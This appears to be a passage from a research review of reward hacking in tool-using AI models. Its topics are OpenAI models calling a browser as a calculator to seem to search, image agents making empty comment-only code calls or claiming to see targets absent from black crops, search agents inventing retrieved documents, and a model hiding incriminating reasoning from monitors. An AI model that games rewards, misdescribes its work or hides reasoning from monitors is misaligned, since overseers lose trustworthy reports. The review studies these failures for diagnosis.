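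Recognizing a test is unlikely to have made GPT-5.4 behave better in the simulation, since the last row of the table shows that the model reasoned about being tested roughly as rarely there as in real use.

The failed forecast is also a clue to the behavior. On similar conversations, GPT-5.4 used the browser as a calculator at least eight times as often in the real product as in the simulation. Something in the product may prompt it, such as the standing instructions or the description of the browser tool, much as an uninformative tag prompted needless searches in Yang and colleagues' experiment. More mundanely, the simulated browser may have been worse at arithmetic or less often available.

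### Four explanations for the later rates

OpenAI states that GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior, which implies that its rate of calculator hacking was above the 322 per 100,000 for invented facts in GPT-5.4. If so, calculator hacking fell by more than 96% in GPT-5.2 and then tripled in GPT-5.4. This looks like a suppressed habit coming back, as extinguished responses sometimes do in animals, but the rates alone do not establish that.

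The habit could have survived only if GPT-5.4 inherited it, either by starting from an earlier model's parameters or by learning from an earlier model's outputs. OpenAI's system cards describe the training of these models only in general terms, so neither can be assumed. Even if GPT-5.4 inherited the habit, something else would have had to strengthen it for the rate to triple, perhaps training on other tasks in which browsing earned reward.

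GPT-5.4 could instead have learned the behavior in its own training, because the original reward was still partly in use or because another reward had a similar flaw. This explains the increase more easily. The behavior would then be a response to a reward that GPT-5.4 received rather than a leftover.

A third possibility is that the users changed rather than the model. The GPT-5.2 conversations date from December and January and the GPT-5.4 ones from two weeks in March, and the later users may have asked more questions that combine facts with arithmetic. The breakdown of the forecast error is evidence against this explaining the whole increase, since older conversations changed no rate by more than a factor of 2.5 and the increase was a factor of 3.2. But that limit is only rough, because it comes from a simulation in which calculator hacking was rare. OpenAI also changes the instructions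 that ChatGPT gives its models. Williams and colleagues found that a typical behavior varied more between weeks with the same model than between one model and the next.

The fourth possibility is grader error. Wrongly flagging one innocent reply in 3,000 would produce almost all of GPT-5.4's rate of 35.2 per 100,000. But the same grader flagged only 1.7 per 100,000 of GPT-5.4's simulated replies, so false alarms could explain the higher rate only if they were triggered by something found mainly in real transcripts. The grader may also have missed more of GPT-5.2's calculator hacking, since OpenAI found GPT-5.4's reasoning slightly easier to monitor.

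Each explanation needs a different test. People could check the grader by reading the 250 or so flagged replies from GPT-5.4 and a sample of both models' unflagged browser calls. To separate the model's effect from that of its users and instructions, OpenAI could run GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on the same conversations, with the same instructions and the real browser. Outsiders could try a rougher version with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Outsiders would also have to reproduce ChatGPT's browser and would not see the models' private reasoning.

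Telling a surviving habit from a new one requires copies of GPT-5.4 saved during training. If the habit survived, the copy from just before reinforcement learning should already have it. If GPT-5.4 learned it anew, the rate of such calls should start near zero and grow, and rollouts with these calls should tend to have higher scores in the training records. A new reward could also have strengthened a weak inherited tendency.

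### What OpenAI reported for later models

The GPT-5.2 system card, from December 2025, gives an overall figure for deception but none for calculator hacking. In samples of pre-release traffic, monitors that read the models' reasoning flagged GPT-5.2 Thinking as deceptive 1.6% of the time, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. These figures include reward hacking, so a drop in calculator hacking may have contributed to the decline. At 11 per 100,000, or 0.011%, calculator hacking would be a tiny part of the remaining 1.6%, although the two figures come from different measurements.

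In March 2026, OpenAI included calculator hacking in an early version of the simulation for GPT-5.4. From the overall results, it judged that the release was unlikely to produce very significant increases in misaligned behavior. Calculator hacking later rose by a large amount in relative terms, but still affected only about one reply in 2,800.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports that some kinds of misalignment were more common in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5.4 and others less common. It does not single out calculator hacking. It also says the estimates probably contain meaningful bias, because simulated rates for GPT-5.4 differed from real ones even on the same conversations.

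In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported no calculator hacking when GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, replied to conversations from GPT-5.5. But this result comes from a simulation, and the forecast for GPT-5.4 had been far too low. If the simulation still had an error of that size, a real rate of about 1 in 10,000 would appear as 1 in 200,000, the limit of what the method can measure.

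An error that large is less likely now. When OpenAI compared simulated and real rates for GPT-5.5, the rates of misaligned behaviors differed by a median factor of 1.5, though several differences were too large to be noise. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore decent evidence that the behavior had become rare, but a count from real use would be better. Even that count would not show whether OpenAI had removed the habit or trained a model that never acquired it.

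Future counts may be harder to interpret because the graders rely partly on the models' reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September, is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. A lower rate of detected deception could therefore mean that a model deceives less or that its deception is harder to see. Calculator hacking should be easier to detect than most kinds of deception, because the tool call records the calculation and a grader can compare it with what the reply implies about a search.

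## Image-reading agents paid a bonus for tool calls

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what reward produced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking. But developers of several image-reading agents have published their reward rules, and some have trained the same model with and without a bonus for tool calls. Their results show more directly what such a bonus does to an agent's habits.

These agents answer questions about an image. The hard questions often concern a small detail in a large image, such as the phone number on a distant sign. The agent can write the coordinates of a rectangle around the sign, and software returns that part of the image enlarged. Some agents instead write Python, which lets them crop the image, draw on it, measure it or do calculations. Most of the agents below began as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that could already answer many of the questions without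 a tool.

### Two rules for paying the bonus

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, found in early attempts that the model seldom zoomed, and often chose the wrong region when it did. They therefore used this reward:

reward = accuracy + format + tool bonus (only if the answer is correct and the rollout contains a zoom)

The format term penalizes badly structured output. The agent gets the bonus only if its answer is correct, but the zoom doesn't need to have helped it reach that answer. The agent gets the bonus at most once per rollout, so a second zoom doesn't increase it.

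Without the bonus, the agent soon stopped zooming. When Zheng and colleagues paid the bonus for wrong answers too, it kept zooming at a low, constant rate. With the conditional bonus, it gradually zoomed more. The table gives the accuracy of each version on three sets of questions about small details in very large images.

| Training | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 68.8% | 65.3% |
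| Reasoning in text only | 88.5% | 75.4% | 60.8% |
| Zoom tool, no bonus | 87.4% | 53.4% | 55.4% |
| Zoom tool, bonus for any answer | 87.4% | 72.1% | 71.8% |
| Zoom tool, bonus for correct answers | 90.1% | 75.1% | 72.6% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that tying the bonus to correct answers is essential, but the version without a bonus is a strange baseline. On HR-Bench 4K, it scored 15 points below the untrained model, while the model trained to reason only in text matched the full DeepEyes agent. Something other than a lack of zooming must have damaged the no-bonus run. The 8K results are better evidence that the tool helps, since text-only training reached 60.8% there and DeepEyes reached 72.6%.

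In *Pixel Reasoner*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on worked examples of cropping images and selecting video frames. The model then used these operations in about 55% of its rollouts. When they went on to reward only correct answers, that share fell to zero within 240 updates. They call this a learning trap. The model still used the operations poorly, so using them lowered its score, and it stopped using them before it could improve.

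To get past this stage, they added a bonus that shrinks as tool use becomes common. Let s be the share of rollouts on a question that use the tool, and n the number of calls in a rollout. A rollout that uses the tool receives

reward = correctness + 0.5 × max(0.3 − s, 0) − 0.05 × (n − 1)

If one rollout in eight uses the tool, the bonus is 0.0875. If two do, each gets 0.025, and if three or more do, the bonus is zero. Unlike the DeepEyes bonus, this bonus does not depend on a correct answer.

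The bonus's effect may shrink less than the bonus itself. When all eight answers are right and each tool user makes one call, the standard GRPO formula gives a single tool user an advantage of +2.65. Two tool users get +1.73 each, or +3.46 together, although the bonus is less than a third as large. On easy questions, then, the pressure to call the tool doesn't fade as the bonus shrinks, but stops when a third rollout uses the tool.

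With this bonus, tool use first dipped, then stayed level for about 150 updates, and later rose to around 80% of training rollouts. The bonus is zero when tool use is above 30%, so it cannot have directly rewarded most of that rise. The calls had probably begun to help. The finished agent was on average 2.5 percentage points more accurate on four benchmarks than the version trained without the bonus.

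The rule also had a loophole, because failed calls earned the bonus too. Su and colleagues trained another version using worked examples that did not show how to recover from mistakes. It made more and more calls that returned error messages, ignored the messages, and answered from what it could already see. It could still collect both the bonus and the reward for a correct answer.

### One block of comments per question

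In a pilot experiment for a later agent, *DeepEyesV2*, Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-VL a Python interpreter instead of the zoom tool. Without a bonus for tool calls, the model occasionally tried to write code early in training, but the code was often faulty. It gradually stopped trying and instead reasoned briefly before answering.

The researchers then added the bonus from DeepEyes. At first it seemed to work, and the model wrote code that ran correctly. But as training went on, the model settled on writing exactly one block of code per question, usually containing only placeholder comments.

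The reward rule can explain both features. One block is enough to earn the bonus, so a second adds nothing. Comments are also safer than working code, because a program can crash or return something misleading, and the agent loses its whole reward, including the bonus, if the answer is wrong. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time without code and 85% of the time with it, and the bonus is 0.2. Answering directly earns 0.90 on average, working code earns 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, and a comment earns 0.90 × 1.2 = 1.08. Zheng and colleagues gave the bonus only for correct answers partly to discourage unnecessary calls, but this condition can favor calls that contain only comments.

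Song and colleagues found the same behavior when they trained CodeDance with a bonus modeled on DeepEyes. The comment that began "No code needed for this task" comes from that run. A block of comments executes without an error, so the scoring program counted it as a successful call. The two teams' models picked up nearly the same habit, as one would expect if they were responding to the rule, whereas superstitions should differ from one learner to the next.

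The bonus did not improve CodeDance's accuracy either. Across seven benchmarks, the version rewarded only for accuracy and format averaged 66.8% with 1.42 turns per question. With the DeepEyes-style bonus, it averaged 65.6% with 2.26 turns. On one set of counting questions, accuracy fell from 89.0% to 83.1%.

Song and colleagues then made the bonus depend on how hard the question was for the model. It is largest when most rollouts fail, and becomes a small penalty when more than about 85% of them succeed. Together with a penalty for code that fails to run, this raised average accuracy to 68.1%. The formula still counts a comment as a successful call, so it could reward empty blocks on hard questions. On easy questions, where an empty block would otherwise be the safest choice, using one now slightly reduces the agent's reward.

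Hong and colleagues dropped the bonus. They first trained the model on worked examples of useful code and searches, then rewarded only accuracy and format. The agent continued to use tools, mostly cropping images for questions about visual details and running calculations for mathematical ones. Evidently, a model can be trained to keep using its tools without a bonus.

### The same agent with and without the bonus

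The pilot experiments started from a model that could barely use the tool, but Kim and colleagues started from Mini-o3. This is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that other researchers had trained to zoom repeatedly while searching images for small details. Kim and colleagues trained it further on about 1,200 questions about three-dimensional space, such as which of two objects a man in a photograph is facing. They tested it on 5,250 multiple-choice questions, sampling eight answers to each. Mini-o3 scored 54.5% before the further training.

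| Further training | Accuracy | Rollouts with a zoom, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 59.2% | about 20% to 2% |
| Correctness and the DeepEyes bonus | 59.9% | about 20% to 100% |
| Correctness only, no tool access | 58.1% | none |
| Correctness and added exploration | 62.9% | about 20% to 3% |
| Correctness and added exploration, no tool access | 57.8% | none |

With the bonus, every rollout eventually contained a zoom, yet accuracy was only 0.7 points higher than with a reward for correctness alone. The extra zooms mostly showed the same parts of the image. Halfway through training, the agent with the bonus made about three times as many crops per question, but crops from different rollouts overlapped as much as without the bonus. Its written reasoning also became shorter and more repetitive. On a separate test of depth perception, its accuracy fell from 77.6% before training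 to 74.5%, compared with 76.7% for the agent trained on correctness alone.

Kim and colleagues also tried the Pixel Reasoner bonus, and zooming rose to nearly 100% within 20 updates. This is puzzling, because the bonus stops once the zooming rate reaches 30%. Perhaps the agent kept earning the bonus on questions where it still seldom zoomed, and training on those raised zooming on all questions.

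### Early tool use as temporary support

The agent trained on correctness alone had almost stopped zooming by the end, but it still scored 1.1 points higher than the agent that never had the tool. Kim and colleagues compare early tool use to scaffolding. In their view, zooming early in training exposes the agent to more varied evidence and reasoning, and what it learns from them remains useful after it stops zooming.

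A gap of 1.1 points is weak evidence for this, mainly because the claim is about two ways of training and each accuracy appears to come from a single training run. Chance in the choice of test questions is a smaller problem. If each agent had answered 5,250 different questions once, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.96 points, and answering the same questions eight times makes it smaller.

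*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* compares versions of two models trained with and without a zoom tool, all tested without it. If zooming during training improves later unaided answers, the versions trained with the tool should have done better. One scored 0.8 points below its counterpart and the other 0.3 points above. During training, the paired versions differed by an average of 1.75 points for one model and 1.91 for the other, so the 1.1-point gap between the two results is well within the usual range.

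Scoring adds further uncertainty. Kim and colleagues used a language model to identify the option chosen in each answer. Human checkers disagreed with it in 3 of 128 cases for the agent trained on correctness alone and 8 of 128 for the agent trained with the bonus. Such errors may partly cancel out, but their rates are larger than the differences in question. The same doubts apply to the 0.7-point gain with the bonus.

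The experiments with added exploration are stronger evidence. To keep the agent's outputs varied, Kim and colleagues rewarded higher entropy whenever it fell below a target. Crops from different rollouts then overlapped less, and the agent's reasoning stayed more varied. Accuracy rose from 59.2% to 62.9% with the tool available but went from 58.1% to 57.8% with it banned, so the added exploration seems to have helped only when the agent could use the tool.

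The resulting gap of 5.1 points is much harder to attribute to chance, even though Kim and colleagues report the best accuracy each run reached during training. The few remaining zooms can't explain the gap either. If the agent zoomed in 3% of its test answers, as it did at the end of training, zooming could add at most 3 points, and only if it corrected a wrong answer every time.

Kim and colleagues also stopped rewarding entropy after the first 60 updates, and accuracy still reached 62.5%. This supports the idea that the early phase matters most, but the experiment changed when exploration was rewarded, not when the tool was available. A more direct test would allow zooming for the first 60 updates, ban it afterward, and repeat the comparison over several runs. For now, the scaffolding account is plausible when combined with added exploration, but little evidence supports it otherwise.

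### Why the habit faded

Mini-o3 had almost stopped zooming after 80 updates, even though no reward term penalized it for zooming. The same thing happened when Kim and colleagues used a larger training set, on which the agent initially used zoom in about 40% of its rollouts, and when they trained a different agent with several tools on medical images. An outcome reward neither encourages nor discourages calls that don't affect the answer, so these calls should have persisted if they were merely useless.

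The simplest explanation is that the calls sometimes hurt accuracy. Before any training, Qwen2.5-VL was right in 23.2% of rollouts that used Su and colleagues' visual operations and 49.5% of text-only rollouts. About 41% of the rollouts with operations ran into an error. Training on correctness alone discourages such calls. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) likewise attributes a model's early avoidance of zooming to the lower reward that zooming brings. Part of the accuracy gap may arise because the model calls the tool on harder questions. That part would not affect GRPO, which compares only rollouts on the same question.

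Mini-o3 was much more skilled with its tool, so clumsiness is a less convincing explanation for its decline. But it had learned to zoom to find small objects, and an enlarged view of one object may distract from a question about how several are arranged. Comparing the accuracy of rollouts from early in training with and without a zoom on the same question would show whether this happened.

Kim and colleagues hypothesize that training favors the shorter path. Zooming declined even though they had already removed two obvious sources of such a preference. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens of each rollout, which reinforces each token of a short correct answer more than each token of a long one, so they used a variant that weights all tokens equally. They also excluded rollouts that ran out of turns instead of scoring them as failures.

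Alternatively, the policy may have increasingly favored whatever it already did most often. Mini-o3 answered directly in about 80% of its rollouts, so this tendency would have reduced zooming. However, Su and colleagues' model started with tool use in 55% of rollouts and also gave it up. Zooming faded in Kim and colleagues' entropy experiment too, even though the added reward worked against this tendency.

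The training method probably sped up the decline. It discards any group in which all the rewards are equal and samples new questions until it has enough groups with differing rewards. Each update therefore excludes the groups in which a useless call would go uncorrected, and compares successes with failures.

Tool calls do not always fade under an outcome reward. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, about 80% of the training data came from collections chosen to encourage zooming, and Qwen2.5-VL kept making some useful calls without a bonus. When the experimenters trained the model without the tool and then offered it, the model hardly used it. Qwen3-VL, a newer model that had learned to zoom before the experiment, behaved much the same whether or not it had the tool during training. An established habit can apparently survive training in which the agent cannot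 act on it.

None of these experiments removed a bonus from an agent that had come to depend on it. Mini-o3 began with a zooming rate of 20%, and a group of eight rollouts at that rate has about an 83% chance of containing both zooming and direct answers. Comparing the two during training can then show that zooming does not help. The agent trained with the bonus ended with a zooming rate of 100%. If its true rate were 99.9%, a group of eight would contain a direct answer less than 1% of the time. With so few direct answers for comparison, even a harmful habit could last a long time after the bonus ended.

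In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that three finished agents, DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and CodeV, called their tools on more than 94% of test questions, although having the tools raised accuracy by at most 3.0 points.

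## Whether the image agents' tool calls contribute to their answers

DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and CodeV may gain so little from their tools because they ignore the results, which would make the calls decorative, or because they use the results on questions they could have answered anyway. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have examined the returned crops, replaced them with other images, and trained a model that never received them. Most of the experiments use V*, which has 191 questions, so one question is worth about half a percentage point.

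### What the crops show

A crop is unlikely to help if it misses the object the question is about. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether each crop contained the object or region in question. They counted tool use as faithful if at least one crop in the rollout contained it. On V*, tool use was faithful in only 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel Reasoner's.

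A tool bonus may make the crops worse. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, trained the same starting model under several rewards and then tested whether another model could answer the V* questions from the crops alone. The crops were sufficient on 28.8% of questions with a reward for accuracy and format, but on 7.9% when the Pixel Reasoner bonus was added. The bonus is the same whatever the crop shows, so the combined reward does little to improve cropping in a model that can already answer from the whole image.

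To find out whether an agent used a crop, one has to change the crop and see whether the answer changes. Checking whether the crop shows the right place is not enough, because an agent may notice that a crop missed and go back to the whole image, or it may make a good crop and then ignore it.

### Noise in place of crops

Liu and colleagues changed the crops in rollouts by DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner while keeping the written reasoning fixed. When they replaced the crops with random noise, DeepEyes's accuracy on V* fell by 0.52 points, a net loss of one question, and Pixel Reasoner's rose by 0.55 points. When they used crops from the wrong part of the image, accuracy fell by 1.05 points for DeepEyes and 1.64 points for Pixel Reasoner. None of these changes was statistically significant.

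Changing the text had a much larger effect. When GPT-4o inserted a mistake into the reasoning, accuracy fell by 13.1 points for DeepEyes and 8.2 for Pixel Reasoner. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the inserted mistake had to support one of the wrong options, whereas image noise supports none of them. A crop showing a plausible wrong answer, such as a red cart where the real one is green, might have lowered accuracy more than noise did.

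Holding the reasoning fixed also limits how much a new crop can change the answer, because the reasoning may already contain it. Zhao and colleagues found that DeepEyes stated or clearly implied an answer before its first zoom on 88.0% of V* questions, and that its final answer was the same in 95.2% of those cases. Asked for the color of a cart, it wrote that the cart was green, chose option D, and then zoomed in. Pixel Reasoner gave an answer before zooming on only 21.8% of questions and CodeV on 8.2%, so early answers can't fully explain those agents' behavior.

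DeepEyes does seem to respond to a tool's result when the result is in words. In *FaithEyes*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had a much larger model judge whether each crop was helpful, and added its verdict and a short reason to what the agent received. Without retraining, DeepEyes's accuracy rose from 84.3% to 86.2% on V* but fell from 70.4% to 68.1% on HR-Bench 8K. Thyme, another agent that processes images with code, improved on all six test sets. *FaithEyes* offers the explanation that a crop by itself does not show whether it is useful. But the larger model's reasons could also have described what it saw, in which case some of the improvement came from that model's ability to interpret images and not from closer attention to the crop.

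### Claims to see what is not there

A more direct test looks at what an agent writes about a crop. Zhao and colleagues kept each V* rollout up to its first tool call, returned an image they chose, and let the agent continue. A judge model then decided whether the agent's next passage claimed that the target was visible. The table gives the share of passages that did.

| Agent | Crop showing the target | Random crop without it | Black image |
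|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.4% | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 97.7% | 56.9% | 95.1% |
| CodeV | 12.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

DeepEyes almost always wrote that the target was visible, whatever the image showed. Pixel Reasoner made this mistake less often when a crop showed something else, but still made it for nearly all the black images. People who labeled a sample of the passages agreed with the judge in 95.6% of the cases with a replaced image, so errors by the judge are unlikely to explain this pattern.

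CodeV makes the opposite error. Given a crop centered on the target, it denied seeing the target 87.9% of the time. This is surprising because Hou and colleagues designed CodeV's reward to make its tool use more faithful. Besides rewarding correct answers, they had a judge model compare each tool result with the question and reward useful evidence. But the judge isn't shown the agent's reasoning, so CodeV loses no reward for misdescribing a good crop.

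CodeV often zooms again after a crop that misses the target, but it also zooms again after crops that show the target, so Zhao and colleagues do not count the extra zooms as evidence that it checked. These zooms may also inflate CodeV's score in Hou and colleagues' evaluation, which required only one crop in a rollout to contain the target. When people labeled the agents' own first crops, 67.5% of CodeV's contained the target, hardly more than DeepEyes's 66.3%.

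To see how DeepEyes's error developed, Zhao and colleagues repeated the model's training and tested copies saved along the way. At first, the model's claims depended a little on the crop. It claimed to see the target in 75.4% of the crops that showed it and 51.7% of those that did not. After 80 updates, it claimed to see the target in 100% of both, so its claims no longer depended on the crop at all.

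Over the same period, the model's tool-free accuracy on V* rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. Zhao and colleagues suspect this improvement caused the false claims. Once a model can answer a question from the whole image, it earns its reward regardless of what it writes about the crop. As a remedy, they later chose training questions on which a correct crop still helped.

The timing fits their explanation, but the correlation does not establish cause. The DeepEyes bonus applied throughout training, and it also does not depend on what the agent writes about the crop. If the early zooms were useful, the finished agent's zooming is an unusual vestigial habit, because training kept rewarding it as it became less useful.

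These results concern the passage an agent writes just after a crop. Zhao and colleagues point out that the results do not measure the crop's effect on the final answer. An agent could describe a crop wrongly and still use information from it, or describe it correctly and then ignore it when answering.

### Agents that depend on their crops

Other image agents behave very differently. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced every crop with one from a random part of the same image. They swapped the crops while the agent was working, so it could react to the wrong crop and ask for another.

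| Agent | V* accuracy, real crops | V* accuracy, random crops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 30.4% |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8% | 23.6% |

Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B often detected that the crop did not match their request. They kept repeating the call and reached the call limit in 84.8% and 59.2% of their rollouts, respectively. As a result, many of their failures were missing answers. When Wang and colleagues forced the agents to answer at the limit, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed well below normal.

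These drops show that the two agents rely on their crops, but not how much the crops improve their answers, because a false result can do more harm than no result.

Even Pixel Reasoner's accuracy depends on its crops in some cases, though a test on V* alone would not have shown this. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, a broader set of questions about detailed images, random crops reduced its accuracy from 64.4% to 49.3%.

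### Removing the tool

Testing an agent without its tool gives a better estimate of the tool's benefit. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, the largest gain from having the tool was CodeV's 3.0 points on V*, or about six questions. With its tool, DeepEyes was 2.0 points less accurate on V* and 1.4 points more accurate on HR-Bench 8K.

The reported tool-call rate of more than 94% fits DeepEyes and CodeV but not Pixel Reasoner. In the detailed results, Pixel Reasoner called its tool on 75.9% of V* questions and only 41.4% of HR-Bench 8K questions. Its gains are therefore small partly because it made fewer calls.

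Wang and colleagues made the same comparison with more agents. DeepEyes's accuracy on V* was 83.3% with or without the tool. Mini-o3 gained 5.5 points from its tool on V* and 21.3 points on VisualProbe, a harder set of visual search questions.

Removing the tool removes the call, the result and the instructions about the tool together, so this method can't identify which of them mattered. It also measures only the net effect, so a tool that corrects ten answers and spoils ten others appears to do nothing.

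### Sorting gains from harms

*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* offers a way to look behind the net figure. The researchers test the same copy of a model with and without the tool and sort the questions by what happened each time:

accuracy with tool − accuracy without tool = call gain + schema gain − call harm − schema harm

Call gain is the share of questions that the model gets wrong without the tool but right after calling it. Call harm is the share that it gets right without the tool but wrong after calling it. The two schema terms cover questions on which the answer changes even though the model makes no call. They are named after the tool's schema, its description in the model's instructions, which might help or distract the model by itself.

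Suppose a model answers 100 questions before and after training, with these invented results:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the tool | 60 | 75 |
| Call gain | +6 | +5 |
| Schema gain | +1 | +1 |
| Call harm | −8 | −3 |
| Schema harm | −2 | 0 |
| Right with the tool | 57 | 78 |

The model improves by 21 questions with the tool available and by 15 without it. The difference of six comes from the tool's net effect, which rises from −3 to +3. It rises because the number of answers the tool harms falls from ten to three. The number it helps also falls, from seven to six, so the improvement is not good evidence that the model has learned to use its tool.

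The researchers split each term into factors. Call gain, for example, is the share of questions the model gets wrong without the tool, times the share of those on which it calls the tool, times the share of those calls that lead to a right answer. In the example, this could be 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.06 before training and 0.25 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.05 afterward. The model's calls succeed more often after training, 25% of the time instead of 20%, but there are fewer failures to correct.

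The real results resemble the invented ones. The researchers followed Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B through training and tested them on six sets of questions. Most of the improvement also appeared when the models had no tool. Training changed the tool's own effect mainly by reducing the harm it did. Fewer calls spoiled answers, and the tool's description interfered less. Training did little to help the models use zooming to correct the mistakes they made without the tool.

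This analysis describes how results change but does not fully explain why. A model may answer the same question differently for reasons unrelated to the tool, and each such change still counts as a gain or a harm. Zooming during training may also have improved the model's accuracy without the tool. A call gain does not show that the returned image helped, because writing the call could itself have improved the answer.

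### Calls that never return an image

Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, tested that last possibility. Replacing a trained agent's crops puts it in a situation it never met in training, which alone could lower its accuracy. Their method, TextCall, avoids this problem by withholding the images during training as well. The model reasons and writes its cropping code as usual, but it always receives the words "Image output skipped" instead of the cropped image, so its crops give it no visual information.

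The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 65,000 worked examples of tool use, once with the images the tools returned and once without them. The version trained without returned images averaged 71.2% on six test sets, compared with 69.8% for the other version. On V*, it answered one fewer question correctly. It took 29% less time per question, partly because it had no returned images to process.

Shao and colleagues conclude that the useful part of a zoom is the text the model writes before any image comes back. To crop an image, the model has to state what it is looking for and where. This may direct its attention to the right part of the original image, which it can still see. If so, writing the call can help even if the cropped image has no effect, much as the simulated agents with no memory kept time by moving their gaze.

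They give two kinds of evidence for this. First, they had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, answer 1,000 questions from the training examples. It got 51.2% right from the question alone and 73.5% with the image. Without the image, but with the first passage of reasoning and the cropping code from the example, it got 73.1%. The text evidently contains much of the information in the image, since its writer could see the image and described it. The text may also suggest the answer, as DeepEyes's first passages often did. The experiment does not show that writing the text helped the writer.

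The second experiment bears more directly on the claim. Shao and colleagues trained three versions of the model on a smaller set of 9,500 examples, without returned images. The version trained on both reasoning and cropping code averaged 73.1% on three test sets. The version trained with an empty command in place of the code averaged 66.3%, and the version trained on code without reasoning averaged 61.8%. Writing coordinates therefore seems to have helped even though no image came back. The benefit was 9.9 points on V*, but on HR-Bench 4K the version with the empty command did slightly better.

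Another comparison in the results weakens the argument. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 73.9% on the six test sets when it answered the questions directly, which is better than either version trained on the 65,000 examples. The trained versions beat the original model only when it had to work as a tool-using agent, where it averaged 60.8%. TextCall therefore shows that returned images added little to a kind of training that had not beaten direct answering, but it does not show that writing a call is better than writing none.

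When Shao and colleagues continued training the two versions with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the model that received images had stopped using its tools by update 300. The TextCall model's tool use also collapsed temporarily, but it recovered and settled at a rate of about 75%.

The outcome reward may have discouraged the calls that returned images, because an image can confuse the model, and left alone the empty calls, which returned only a fixed phrase that couldn't. The survival of the empty calls is therefore no evidence that they helped. The TextCall model's average on the six test sets fell from 71.2% to 69.3% during this training, mainly because it got worse at questions about three-dimensional space.

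Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they used one base model, one collection of examples and one random seed, and that their tests mostly concern perception. They also expect that returned images will matter on tasks where words can't replace what the image shows. The model matters as well as the task, since Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B depend heavily on their crops on V*, one of the six test sets in the TextCall experiment. Shao and colleagues left Qwen3-VL out because it had already learned to use images in this way. Their results therefore apply to models learning from these examples, not to image agents in general.

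### What each test can establish

Wang and colleagues separate the effect of a call from the effect of its result within a single rollout. They interrupt the agent, make it choose an answer, and subtract the probability of the most likely wrong option from that of the right one. They measure this margin before a call, after the call with the real crop, and after the same call with a random crop. The last two conditions differ only in the image, so the difference in margin between them is the effect of what the crop shows.

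For DeepEyes on V*, the margin rose by an average of 0.41 with the real crop and 0.36 with a random one. About seven eighths of the rise therefore did not depend on the crop's content. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the margin rose by 0.20 with the real crop and hardly at all with a random one.

DeepEyes is just as accurate when it has no tool and reasons its way to an answer, so its result may not show that writing a call helps. Perhaps the first measurement interrupts the model before it has finished working, and any further step would have raised the margin.

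Mini-o3 shows how far apart the tests can be for the same agent. Random crops cost it 64.2 points on V* and removing the tool cost it 5.5, while the content of an average crop moved the margin by only 0.06, about the same as for DeepEyes. These figures are compatible. A few good crops can decide an answer while most crops add little, and false crops can send the agent on a search that never ends. Each test answers a different question:

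| What the experimenter does | What this can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the result | Whether the result influences the agent's text or answer | Whether the agent needed the call, since a false result can do harm that no result would |
| Removes the tool | Whether having the tool improves accuracy | Whether the result, the call or the instructions made the difference |
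| Sorts gains from harms | Whether a small net effect hides larger opposite ones, and how training changed them | Whether the result caused the gains |
| Withholds the result in training | Whether a model can learn to do as well without it | Whether an agent trained with real results uses them |

DeepEyes's answers hardly change when its crops are replaced, and it does about as well without the tool, so most of its calls on these questions are decorative and unnecessary. Its bonus is enough to explain why it makes them. Many of Mini-o3's calls do contribute to its answers, at least when it searches for small objects. Both agents started from the same model, so the difference must come from how their developers trained them.

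## Search agents that do not use what they find

A search agent that ignores a retrieved page can often still answer from memory, because the underlying model was originally trained on a great deal of text, probably including most of Wikipedia. This makes unused searches harder to detect than unused calculations. A program's output is usually a value that goes straight into the answer, so one can compare the two. A retrieved page influences the answer only through the model's reading of it, so an agent that found a fact on the page may write the same sentence as one that ignored the page and remembered the fact.

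Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *R1-Searcher* that their model sometimes made up search results during development. It wrote its own "documents" between the tags reserved for search results, without having sent a query. The team added a rule against this to the reward.

### Tool-call hacking

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, gave the name tool-call hacking to a less obvious form of the problem. An agent does it if it earns high rewards by making well-formed tool calls and giving correct answers, while its reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what the tools return. They trace the problem to the usual reward for research agents:

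R = λ × format + (1 − λ) × correctness

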